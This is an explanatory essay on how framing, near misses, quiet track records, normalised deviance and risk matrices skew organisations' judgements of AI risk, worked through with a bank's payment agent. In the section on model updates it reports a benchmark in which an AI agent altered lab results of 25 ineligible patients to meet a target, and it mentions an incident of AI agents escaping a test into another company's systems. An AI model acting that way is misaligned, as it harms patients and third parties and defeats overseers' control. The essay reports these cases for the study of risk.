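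Suppose the bank's agent is worth $2m a year more than having staff do the same work. If the bank buys the mitigations for B and C, their cost and the remaining expected losses from all three risks come to $1.33m a year, so the agent is still worth $0.67m. A manager who overestimates the probability of C threefold, at 0.015, would put the total at $2.33m and scrap the agent. On expected loss alone, that mistake costs the bank $0.67m a year, much more than the net $0.05m a year it lost when the optimistic manager turned down the mitigation for B.

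The bank might still be right to scrap the agent if a $200m loss would ruin it. It should then give that as its reason, rather than raise the probability to justify the decision. It should also count the wrong payments and data leaks that its staff would cause without the agent. A pessimistic estimate is especially hard to correct once the agent is gone, because the bank will never see how often the agent would have failed. Its best remaining evidence would be the record of banks that kept their agents.

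## How the description of a risk changes the decision

Two boards can accept the same estimate for risk C, the runaway series of wrong payments, and still decide differently because one board's report gives a 0.5% chance of disaster and the other's gives a 99.5% chance of a normal year. This is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by describing the same facts differently. Researchers can detect a framing effect without knowing the true probability, which is useful for studying AI risks.

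In 1998 the psychologist Irwin Levin and two colleagues sorted framing experiments into three kinds:

- Risky choice framing describes the outcomes of a safe option and a risky one either as gains or as losses.
- Attribute framing describes a single feature positively or negatively, for example an AI tool that is right 80% of the time or wrong 20% of the time.
- Goal framing describes either the benefit of acting or the harm of failing to act, as in "testing the agent will prevent losses" and "not testing the agent will lead to losses".

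Attribute framing has fairly consistent effects in experiments, but meta-analyses of goal framing, many of them about health messages, report very small effects that are mostly not statistically significant. Stressing what could be lost by doing nothing may therefore be a weak way to persuade a board to pay for safety.

### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) contains the best-known example of risky choice framing. Students were asked to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people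 would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option.

Prospect theory explains the switch with a reference point, the outcome a person treats as neutral. Anything better counts as a gain and anything worse as a loss. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. The exponent makes each extra life or dollar count slightly less than the one before.

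Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 200^0.88, or about 106. A one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 600^0.88, or about 93, so the certain option wins. For deaths, the comparison is between 400^0.88, about 195, and two thirds of 600^0.88, about 186, with both multiplied by −2.25. The gamble is now slightly less bad. (These sums leave out decision weights, and they apply to lives a formula estimated from choices about money.)

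The 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Loss aversion does not explain the disease result, though people often cite it, because multiplying both options by the same number cannot change which is better. It matters when one option mixes gains and losses, as in a coin toss for equal stakes, which most people refuse.

A frame may also work by changing what people think of first. *A meta analysis of query theory* combined 27 papers and found that frames shifted the order in which considerations came to mind by about 0.34 standard deviations. The order and content of these thoughts partly explained people's choices.

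The disease result has replicated well, although later effects are smaller. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) tested it and 12 other effects on 36 samples totalling 6,344 participants, and found it again at roughly half to two thirds of its original size. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a broader meta-analysis of 146 experiments, found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations when different people read different versions. It also found signs of publication bias, so the true average is probably lower.

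Gaines (2025) tested a more realistic version in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, asking 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 about loosening COVID restrictions. The share choosing the certain option differed by only about five percentage points between the two frames, which was not statistically significant. Gaines had written "200 of those 600 people", which may have made it easier to see that the two versions described the same outcomes. Most other pandemic replications did find the effect. Experience with such decisions may not remove it, since Kahneman later recalled that Tversky had found the effect among public-health officials, who met the inconsistency with "embarrassed silence".

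### A company that thinks it is behind

A reference point can be the present situation, a hope or a target. Tversky and Kahneman describe a gambler who has lost $140 at the racetrack and is considering a $10 bet that could win it all back. If he compares the outcomes with his present wealth, he could gain $140 or lose $10. If he compares them with what he had that morning, he could break even or be down $150. The theory predicts that he is more likely to bet in the second case, and bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day.

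A company that measures itself against a competitor is in a similar position. Suppose the bank wants to earn $10m more than last year, to match a rival that already has an AI agent. A careful launch would certainly bring in an extra $4m. A rushed launch has a 40% chance of bringing in $10m and a 60% chance of losing $1m, so on average it would bring in $0.6m less than the careful launch. The figures are invented, and the last column uses the 1992 estimates, including decision weights.

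| Comparison | Careful launch | Rushed launch | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With last year's profit | Certain gain of $4m | 40% chance of gaining $10m, 60% chance of losing $1m | Careful |
| With the target | Certain shortfall of $6m | 40% chance of no shortfall, 60% chance of an $11m shortfall | Rushed |

Research on managers supports parts of this account. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) drew on studies of how executives think about risk. They concluded that managers are quite insensitive to probability estimates, decide largely according to how their attention is focused on critical performance targets, and distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. Such a manager might see the rushed launch as a bold business decision and never ask whether the chance of success was 40% or 20%.

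*Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (Laughhunn, Payne and Crum, 1980) reports an experiment in which 224 managers from North America and Europe made hypothetical choices, such as between a certain loss of $10 and an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. For some groups, the researchers raised the stakes to thousands or millions of dollars of company money. Overall, 71% of the managers preferred to gamble when the outcomes were below the target of zero.

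The pattern changed when a loss could ruin the company. The researchers told 75 of the managers that losing $20m might bankrupt their firm. Of these, 34 had avoided risk when the losses were smaller, and 48 did so when bankruptcy was possible. March and Shapira attribute this to managers' attention moving between the target and the point at which the firm would fail. Managers who focus on the target take more risk as they fall further behind it, while those who focus on survival take less. *Aspirations or survival* provides some causal evidence from randomised studies. In the first study, people focused on the target chose the risky option more often when they were below it than above it.

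Real investment decisions fit this only roughly. In *Less Likely to Fail*, Audia and Greve (2006) examined factory expansion at 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995. As performance fell further below target, small firms took less risk, while large firms took more or did not change. They argue that this is because large firms can survive more bad years, so their managers stay focused on the target. By that reasoning, a large technology company that is behind its rivals is more likely to rush a launch than a small one close to running out of money.

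The last part of that prediction may not hold for AI. A small developer might believe that it will fail unless it catches up, in which case the careful launch also threatens its survival. Rushing could then make sense for its owners, who lose nothing more if a company that was going to fail anyway fails in a worse way. The developer's customers could still lose a great deal, but that would be a problem of incentives rather than bias.

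Describing AI development as a race may encourage managers to measure themselves against the leader. However, "we are in a race" and "we have a safety problem" draw attention to different facts, and both can be true, so a manager who responds to them differently is not necessarily being inconsistent. Experiments on AI messages, such as those on headlines described earlier, have mostly measured public attitudes. To test managers, researchers could give them all the same launch decision, with the same figures for competitors and safety, and change only whether the covering note compared expected profit with last year's or with the leading rival's. If managers who saw the comparison with the rival chose the rushed launch more often, the reference point would be the likely reason.

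### Telling people how often an AI is wrong

Vicente and Matute directly tested attribute framing with an AI system. They asked 175 university students to act as clinicians and classify images of tissue samples as positive or negative, according to which of two colours was more common. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples. It was wrong about all ten samples of one type and right about the other 50, an error rate of 16.7%. Before starting, some students read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. The students then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

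The main measure was how often students misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| What students read | Students | Errors with the AI's advice | Errors after the AI was switched off | Students' estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 64 | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| 80% correct | 52 | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| Nothing | 59 | 29% | 19% | 22% |

The paper's statistical tests do not establish that stressing errors worked better than stressing accuracy, although its abstract reports this and the error rates fall in the order a framing effect would produce. The only significant difference between groups was between the students who read "20% wrong" and those who read nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. A rough 95% interval for the seven-point gap between the two frames runs from about −5 to 19 points, so the results are compatible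 with either no framing effect or a substantial one. The students' estimates are also hard to reconcile with a simple framing effect, since those who had read "80% correct" thought the AI made the most errors.

Earlier results conflict as well. Vicente and Matute cite one study in which the wording, "80% correct" or "20% incorrect", affected how people used an automated aid. They also cite a study by Kim and Song in which people were more cautious when given either figure than when given none, but the two framings did not differ in effect. There is better evidence that people follow an AI's advice less readily once they have some figure for its performance. No participant in these experiments was asked to rank the AI's errors against other risks or to spend money on reducing them.

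### Years, costs and burdens of proof

Whoever writes a risk report also has to choose the period it covers. The chance of C is 0.5% in one year, but about 4.9% over ten years (1 − 0.995^10) if the probability stays the same and the years are independent. A board with the 1% threshold described earlier would dismiss the first figure and discuss the second. In 1978, Slovic and two colleagues found that the period also affected people's intentions to wear seat belts. Of the people who read about the risk of injury over a lifetime of driving, 39% expected to wear a seat belt more often, compared with 10% of those who read about the risk of a single trip.

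The period should not change the bank's decision. Over ten years the mitigation would cost $2m and save about $5m, the same ratio as $0.2m and $0.5m in one year. But the risk and the cost have to cover the same period, because comparing a one-year saving of $0.5m with a ten-year cost of $2m would make the mitigation look like a waste of money. For AI, a ten-year figure also assumes that the bank will run much the same system for ten years. If it expects to replace the agent after three years, a chance of about 1.5% over the agent's life is easier to defend.

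The period over which a cost is stated also affects how large it seems. In a field experiment with the savings app Acorns, about 30% of new users signed up when the app offered to save $5 a day for them, but only about 7% when it offered to save $150 a month. A risk manager could describe the cost of the mitigation for C as $0.2m a year or as about $550 a day.

The way a cost is described can affect whether people accept it. Tversky and Kahneman report that people were more willing to accept a certain loss instead of a larger but uncertain one when the researchers called the certain loss an insurance premium. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) add that people may accept a bad outcome more easily as a cost than as a loss that brings nothing in return. A safety team's budget can be seen either way. In a good year it appears in the accounts as money spent with nothing to show for it, while a proposal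 might call it protection for the bank's $150m of capital.

Calling a mitigation "protection" can also make it sound more effective than it is. In an unpublished study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people valued a vaccine less when it was said to work in half of all cases than when it was said to work perfectly against one of two equally common strains of a virus. Either way, it lowered the chance of disease from 20% to 10%. If half of all runaway payments would go to new recipients, the bank could likewise say that a mitigation "halves the risk of runaway payments" or that it "eliminates runaway payments to new recipients". The second description sounds better, but the remaining risk is the same.

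Changing who has to prove their case changes the decision rule as well as the wording. Suppose the bank will accept C only if its yearly probability is below 0.002, and its agents have run for 20 system-years without a runaway payment. At 95% confidence, this record is consistent with any probability up to about 0.14, so it doesn't prove whether the agent is safe enough. If critics must prove that the agent is unsafe, as NASA's engineers had to do with the space shuttle, the bank launches it. If the project team must prove that it is safe, the bank waits, possibly for a very long time, because proving this from the record alone would take about 1,500 system-years without a failure. An organisation should choose between these rules according to which mistake would do more harm. Opening a meeting with "Is there any reason not to launch?" can put the burden of proof on critics without anyone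 noticing.

### When the wording is evidence

Responding to a frame can be reasonable, because a speaker's choice of words can carry information. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found that people were more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it had started full, and that listeners could work out from the wording how the glass had started. A colleague's wording can similarly reveal whether they are worried. Suppose that half of the bank's engineers are worried about the agent. If worried engineers write "0.5% chance of failure" 80% of the time and the others 40% of the time, a manager who reads those words should raise the estimated chance that the writer is worried from one half to two thirds.

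Vicente and Matute may have sent a signal of this kind in their instructions. They introduced both accuracy figures with "It is important to note that", so students could reasonably have taken "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" as a warning from someone who knew the system.

In a related objection to the disease problem, the psychologist David Mandel suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make that certain option better than the one described in terms of deaths. *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013), a post on the research blog Data Colada, tested this by making the numbers precise and still found the effect. But when the political scientist James Druckman described the certain option in full, with 200 people saved and 400 dying, people no longer preferred either option. Some people may therefore be responding to what a description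 leaves out.

Tversky and Kahneman did not regard every reversal as irrational, because looking for other ways to describe a problem takes effort, but they thought people would still want their preferences not to depend on the frame. The argument that wording conveys information is also weaker when a company's template fixes the wording, which is then not evidence of the writer's beliefs. A company could tell its risk committee that the wording comes from a template, then give half of the members the yearly figure for C and the other half the ten-year figure. If the two halves still chose differently, hidden information in the wording would be a poor explanation.

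Information implied by the wording of a choice cannot justify picking an option that leaves people worse off whatever happens. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. In the first, 84% preferred a certain gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $750. Combined, the majority's choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. All 86 people who saw the combined options chose the better pair, but 73% of those who saw the decisions separately chose the worse one. A bank could make the same mistake if its product committee always took the certain profit and its risk committee always gambled on avoiding a loss, and neither committee would find anything wrong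 with its own decisions.

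## How near misses and uneventful use lower the sense of danger

Suppose the bank's agent starts sending the same payment repeatedly one evening, and an employee who happens to be working late notices and stops it before the bank loses any money. The bank could truthfully report either that staff caught the problem within minutes or that luck saved it from a $200m loss. The incident is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, partly by chance. It should make the bank more worried about risk C, the runaway payments, because it shows that such a series can start. In experiments, however, people often respond to near misses by taking more risk. Long periods without trouble also reassure people, with better reason, but usually more than they should. Most of this research concerns spaceflight and natural hazards, and its extension to AI companies is recent and rests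 on analogy.

### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, looked for it among students and NASA employees and contractors. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Their ratings were about the same after a near miss as after a success, but significantly different after a failure.

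Pilots seem to do the same. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a study in which 142 pilots read fictional accounts of colleagues who took off into doubtful weather though they weren't qualified to fly on instruments. The pilots judged the close calls much as they judged the flights that ended safely, although the close calls may have needed much more luck.

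Judging a decision by its result can be reasonable, because an observer who knows little about how a manager worked can learn something from whether the mission succeeded. By the same reasoning, a near miss should count against the manager, because something went wrong. An organisation that treats a near miss as a plain success ignores that information and has no reason to ask the manager what happened.

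### Why some near misses reassure and others alarm

In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley examined what people do after a near miss. In one experiment, students ran the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover and could consult estimates of possible wheel damage. All of them saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph of near-miss information. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

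They might have concluded that failure was less likely than they had thought, which could be a fair inference from earlier escapes. Dillon and Tinsley found that this explanation did not fit well. People felt less at risk after reading about near misses, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A near miss could therefore change an organisation's decisions without changing its risk register. The bank's manager might leave C at 0.005 and still lose interest in paying for the mitigation.

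Whether a near miss lowers the sense of danger depends on how people see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered that effect and encouraged more precautions. Their studies covered decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, among groups with different levels of expertise.

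If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may conclude that the city can cope with hurricanes or that it was lucky. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one. Mentioning the harm that nearly occurred makes residents more likely to draw the second conclusion. Dillon thinks near misses affect people mainly by changing how dangerous an event feels, rather than how likely they think it is, which agrees with the 2008 results.

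People asking for a security budget face the same choice. A reader of *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), a Schneier on Security blog post about this research, compared two ways to describe the risk. Someone could say that attackers have probed the network 10,000 times and never got in, or that after 10,000 probes they will sooner or later find a weakness.

People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 people recruited online, that measures this tendency. Scores helped predict how people responded to a fictional near miss. A bank's response to the same incident could therefore depend on who was in charge of the agent.

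AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for safety professionals, goes too far in calling the evidence that near misses reassure more often than they alarm "unequivocal". In 1996 Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina after many people there had evacuated, and Hurricane Fran threatened the state soon afterwards. Dillon recounts that the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for signs that residents now distrusted the warnings, and found that the unnecessary evacuation had played only a minor part in residents' decisions about Fran. In real decisions, the many other considerations, such as the forecast for the new storm, may outweigh an effect that is clear in an experiment.

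Some reassurance is justified, because a near miss is also evidence about the safeguards. Suppose the bank had thought there was a 1% chance each year that a runaway series would start and a 50% chance that nobody would stop it in time, which makes the chance of C 0.5%. After one series that somebody stopped, it might reasonably raise the first figure to 2% and lower the second to one third. The chance of C is then about 0.67%, higher than before even though the bank is now more confident that someone would stop a series. If an automatic payment limit had stopped the series, the bank could lower the second figure further, because the limit will still be there next time, while the employee who was working late may not be.

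### What a quiet record can show

Most of the time the bank has no near misses to interpret, only an agent that seems to work. Suppose it thinks the agent is equally likely to be safe, with a 0.1% chance of a serious failure each year, or fragile, with a 10% chance. A fragile agent gets through five years without a failure 59% of the time (0.9^5), and a safe one 99.5% of the time (0.999^5). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is fragile after five quiet years is

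0.590 / (0.590 + 0.995) = 0.37

Five years without a failure have therefore lowered the bank's estimate only from 50% to 37%. The table continues the calculation, and its last column gives the highest yearly failure rate at which a failure-free run of the given length would still occur 5% of the time. This limit doesn't depend on the bank's initial estimate.

| Quiet years | Probability that the agent is fragile | Average yearly chance of failure | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
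|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.1% | no limit |
| 5 | 37% | 3.8% | 45% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.2% | 14% |
| 44 | 1% | 0.2% | 7% |

The bank is right to feel somewhat safer as quiet years pass, but not necessarily safe enough to drop a mitigation. The mitigation for C pays for itself whenever the yearly probability is above 0.2%, and on these assumptions the average would fall below that only after about 44 quiet years.

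Near misses can provide evidence much faster. Suppose the bank starts logging near misses in the sixth year and records one, but no loss. If such a year has a 40% chance of happening with a fragile agent and a 2% chance with a safe one, it is 20 times as likely with a fragile agent. The probability that the agent is fragile should therefore rise from 37% to 92%. A manager who counts the year as one more success will instead lower it to 35%.

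All this assumes that each year is a separate test under the same conditions. If the bank collects its 20 years by running 20 copies of one agent for a single year, the copies share the same flaws and encounter the same year's events. A fault that appears only when payment rules change would not show up in any copy unless the rules changed that year.

The record also has to distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether to intervene when a self-driving car is about to do something unsafe. It can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. They showed that when a log counts failures without giving their type, even an analyst who tries to make cautious assumptions can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. A bank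 that counts "agent errors" has a similar problem if the total mixes good payments the agent blocked with bad ones it let through.

### What happens to the record when the model changes

An incident-free record is evidence about a particular system and the way the organisation used it. Banks can use the same vault door for decades, but they may replace an AI model several times in a few years. The old model's record is still informative after each replacement, but relying on it fully would assume that nothing important had changed.

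Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, offer a way to decide how much old evidence should count in new conditions. In their example, a self-driving car has operated without failures in winter and is about to operate in summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about everything else, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones. Each additional winter scenario adds less, because winter driving can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

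In that example the car's software stays the same, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. Nobody has shown what discount would suit a bank's agent. If it also reduced the past record to about an eighth, 20 quiet years would count as 2.4 after the change, and the highest plausible failure rate would rise from 14% to about 71%.

The assumption that the new version is no worse may also be wrong, since a model can improve on average and still fail at things its predecessor could do. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found many such cases in updates of fairly small open models. In one update, the old version correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and the new one chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, each of five updates got 10 to 17 problems wrong that the old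 version had solved, or at least 8% of them. If the bank's uneventful record depended on the agent handling a particular kind of instruction correctly, a model that is better overall could still get that kind wrong.

Safety does not reliably improve with each version either. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave AI agents 40 simulated work tasks in which breaking a rule would help them meet a target. In one, an agent changed the lab results of 25 ineligible patients so they could join a clinical trial. The researchers also compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the rate of serious violations had risen in four product families and fallen in five. Each rate is a single estimate from about 80 runs per model, so some of the changes may be noise, but the results do not support the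 assumption that newer models are safer.

The best result in that study also shows that a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. Claude Opus 4.7 had no serious violations in 80 runs, but because the runs covered only 40 different scenarios, Li and colleagues calculate that its true failure rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as 8.8%.

An organisation that buys its model from a developer may not know when to restart its count of months without an incident. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers sometimes update the models they host without announcing it or changing the address customers use to reach them. A bank's dashboard could then show 20 incident-free months even though the current version had been running for only two weeks.

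### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

An organisation that draws too much comfort from a good record can also relax its safety standards. Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because no disaster has followed them. The term comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

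Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. The designers did not expect the gas to damage the rings, but after some flights engineers found that it had. They studied the damage and made repairs such as adding heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle returned safely again. According to Retro Report's *Lessons From the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived the requirements for the O-rings, which in effect made a little erosion acceptable. When worse erosion appeared, people compared it with the erosion they had already accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed none.

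The physicist Richard Feynman gives an example of this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The beam wasn't designed to crack, so the crack means that the design has failed and that nobody knows how deep the next crack will go.

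He found the same drift in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. Engineers originally wanted sample parts to run for twice as long as the part they were certifying. For some turbine blades, NASA instead set the limit at the running time at which inspectors had already found cracks. It then argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke.

Feynman also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The safe flights could not have justified that confidence. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last launch. The chance of such a run was about 79% if the engineers were right, and almost 100% if the managers were. Someone who thought the two figures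 equally likely before those flights should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after them. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Engineers' estimates also varied widely, so the split between engineers and managers was less clear than this suggests. For failures caused by the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers put the probability at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300 and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, 121 of which had failed in nearly 2,900 flights, was a better starting point for estimating the risk from the boosters. NASA officials rejected the comparison, arguing that those rockets had carried no crew and that with a crew the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

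Feynman and Vaughan interpreted the managers differently. Feynman thought that officials had fooled themselves, but he allowed that they might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability for other people's benefit. Vaughan had expected to find deliberate misconduct. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts how the original records changed her mind. NASA had followed its decision process consistently, and its staff believed that they understood the problem and had it under control. She calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment" in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. If she is right, punishing rule-breakers would not have helped, because people were following rules that had gradually weakened.

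Pressure to launch still affected the decision. On the night before the flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. By then the burden of proof had shifted to the engineers, who did not have enough data to prove that the cold made a launch unsafe.

Knowing how this story ended invites outcome bias. Engineers on any complicated project find unexpected faults, decide that some are tolerable and carry on, and usually this is right. NASA's reasoning was poor even before the accident because it treated survival as a substitute for understanding the cause. The bank could make the same mistake if its staff had to approve every payment above $10,000, and the team raised the limit to $50,000 and then $250,000 because nothing had gone wrong. A year without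 problems at the $10,000 limit is weak evidence that the $250,000 limit is safe, since a single unapproved payment could then be 25 times as large.

### Whether AI companies are drifting in the same way

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the companies building the most advanced AI systems are open to the same process. They base this on Challenger and two other disasters. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had got used to handling small faults with informal workarounds. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing had gradually given a piece of flight software more power over the plane while letting it rely on a single sensor, and had assessed each change as acceptable. From these cases and earlier research they take four mechanisms, and they argue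 that all four now operate in AI companies:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Developers compete with each other, and governments treat AI as a matter of national rivalry, so people who want to delay a release have to prove that it is dangerous.
- False assurance comes from past success. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster in use, the company takes this as proof that both the model and the tests are good.
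- Structural secrecy is the loss of safety information between teams that have different jobs and different bosses, even when nobody is hiding anything.
- Weakened oversight leaves companies to check themselves. Developers write, run and enforce most of their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did certification work on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

False assurance is the mechanism closest to the near-miss experiments. Barkett and colleagues mention a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test and into another company's systems. People could see this either as a problem that the companies dealt with or as a disaster that almost happened.

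The evidence for the mechanisms is uneven. Competition between developers is obvious, and several safety researchers have left their companies complaining that products came first. It is less clear that oversight of AI has weakened, since Barkett and colleagues describe it as embryonic and it may never have been strong. Deviance also requires a standard to depart from. They argue that when an industry has no settled standard, its current practice becomes the standard, so a practice that would look reckless in an older industry may never register as a departure. That worry is reasonable, but it is about companies that started with low standards rather than companies that drifted away from high ones.

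A larger problem is that they chose three disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly. They say such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. Predicting anything about AI companies would also require knowing how many organisations with the same four mechanisms never had a disaster.

How well the four mechanisms predict disaster depends on how common they are in organisations that avoid it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of organisations with a hazardous technology have a disaster in a given decade, and that 90% of those show all four mechanisms beforehand. If 80% of the organisations that avoid disaster also show all four, then finding them in a company raises its estimated chance of disaster from 1% to only 1.1%. If only 10% do, the estimate rises to about 8%. Studying disasters can help establish the 90% figure, but researchers would have to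 study organisations that stayed safe to learn how common the mechanisms are among them.

Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries. They take this as evidence that it occurs wherever organisations manage risk under competitive pressure. But if it is that common, it is a poor predictor of which organisations are heading for disaster, since even commercial aviation, which is extremely safe, shows signs of it.

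Barkett and colleagues answer that AI companies are worse placed than the earlier organisations. They say these companies are young, their systems are harder to inspect than an O-ring, and all four mechanisms operate at once, whereas the older cases had them singly. The last point is doubtful, since they also say that the three disasters shared a pattern involving all four. The first two are more persuasive, but other differences favour AI companies. Many employ large safety teams, and their leaders discuss these dangers more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help if the organisation's structure stays the same, though they concede that this is hard to verify.

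Barkett and colleagues also admit they have no proof that drift is happening. AI companies have revised their safety policies several times, which could mean that their standards are slipping or that they are learning. To tell the difference, Barkett and colleagues suggest checking when each revision happened and whether it tightened or loosened the policy. A company that is learning should change its policy after new safety findings, while one that is drifting should loosen its policy after a competitor's release. The revision histories are public, so researchers could do this now. They would have to be careful when a competitor's release is also evidence about safety. A company that relaxes a rule after a rival has operated without it for a year might be giving in to pressure, learning from the rival's experience, or mistaking the rival's luck for proof that the rule was unnecessary.

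## How scoring and reporting change a risk's rank

The biases described so far affect how one person or team judges a risk. An organisation must then turn many such judgements into a single ranking, which can put risks in the wrong order even if every estimate is right. The usual tool is the risk matrix, a grid that rates each risk by category of likelihood and impact. Its mathematical faults are well established, but there is much less evidence on how often they change what organisations do, and hardly any of it concerns AI.

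### The bank's risks on a grid

Suppose the bank scores likelihood from 1 to 5, for yearly probabilities of under 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 20%, 20 to 50% and over 50%. It also scores impact from 1 to 5, for losses of under $0.5m, $0.5m to $2m, $2m to $10m, $10m to $50m and over $50m. It multiplies the two scores to get a rating.

| Risk | Likelihood score | Impact score | Rating | Rating after mitigation | Expected loss |
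|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong answers to customers | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | $0.18m |
| B: a leak of customer data | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 or 9 | $0.5m |
| C: a runaway series of wrong payments | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | $1m |

C ties with A, although C's expected loss is over five times as large. The estimates are the same as before, so the scoring causes the whole error. C's cell in the grid covers risks ranging from a 0.9% chance of losing $200m (an expected loss of $1.8m) to a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $60m (an expected loss of $600).

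The matrix also obscures what the mitigations achieve. Halving A's probability lowers its rating from 5 to 4, while halving C's changes nothing. (B's rating depends on which category includes exactly 5%.) A manager who had to lower the bank's total score would therefore prefer A's mitigation to C's, even though, of the two, only C's pays for itself.

Multiplying the scores has no mathematical justification either, because they are ordinal, which means they show order but not how far apart things are. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, remarks that people would hesitate to multiply "high risk" by "moderate impact" but readily do so once the words have numbers attached. If the bank added its scores instead, all three risks would get 6. Krisper also reports that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale. If the bank's assessors gave 4 instead of 5 and 2 instead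 of 1, the products for A and C would both rise to 8, almost level with B's.

### When a matrix is worse than guessing

The best-known critique of these grids, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* by the risk analyst Tony Cox (2008), showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes under 10%. It can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Krisper repeats an example from Cox and colleagues that uses an American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both spills count as frequent, but an ounce is "negligible", so the standard rates the first machine medium and the second high. Over a week the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

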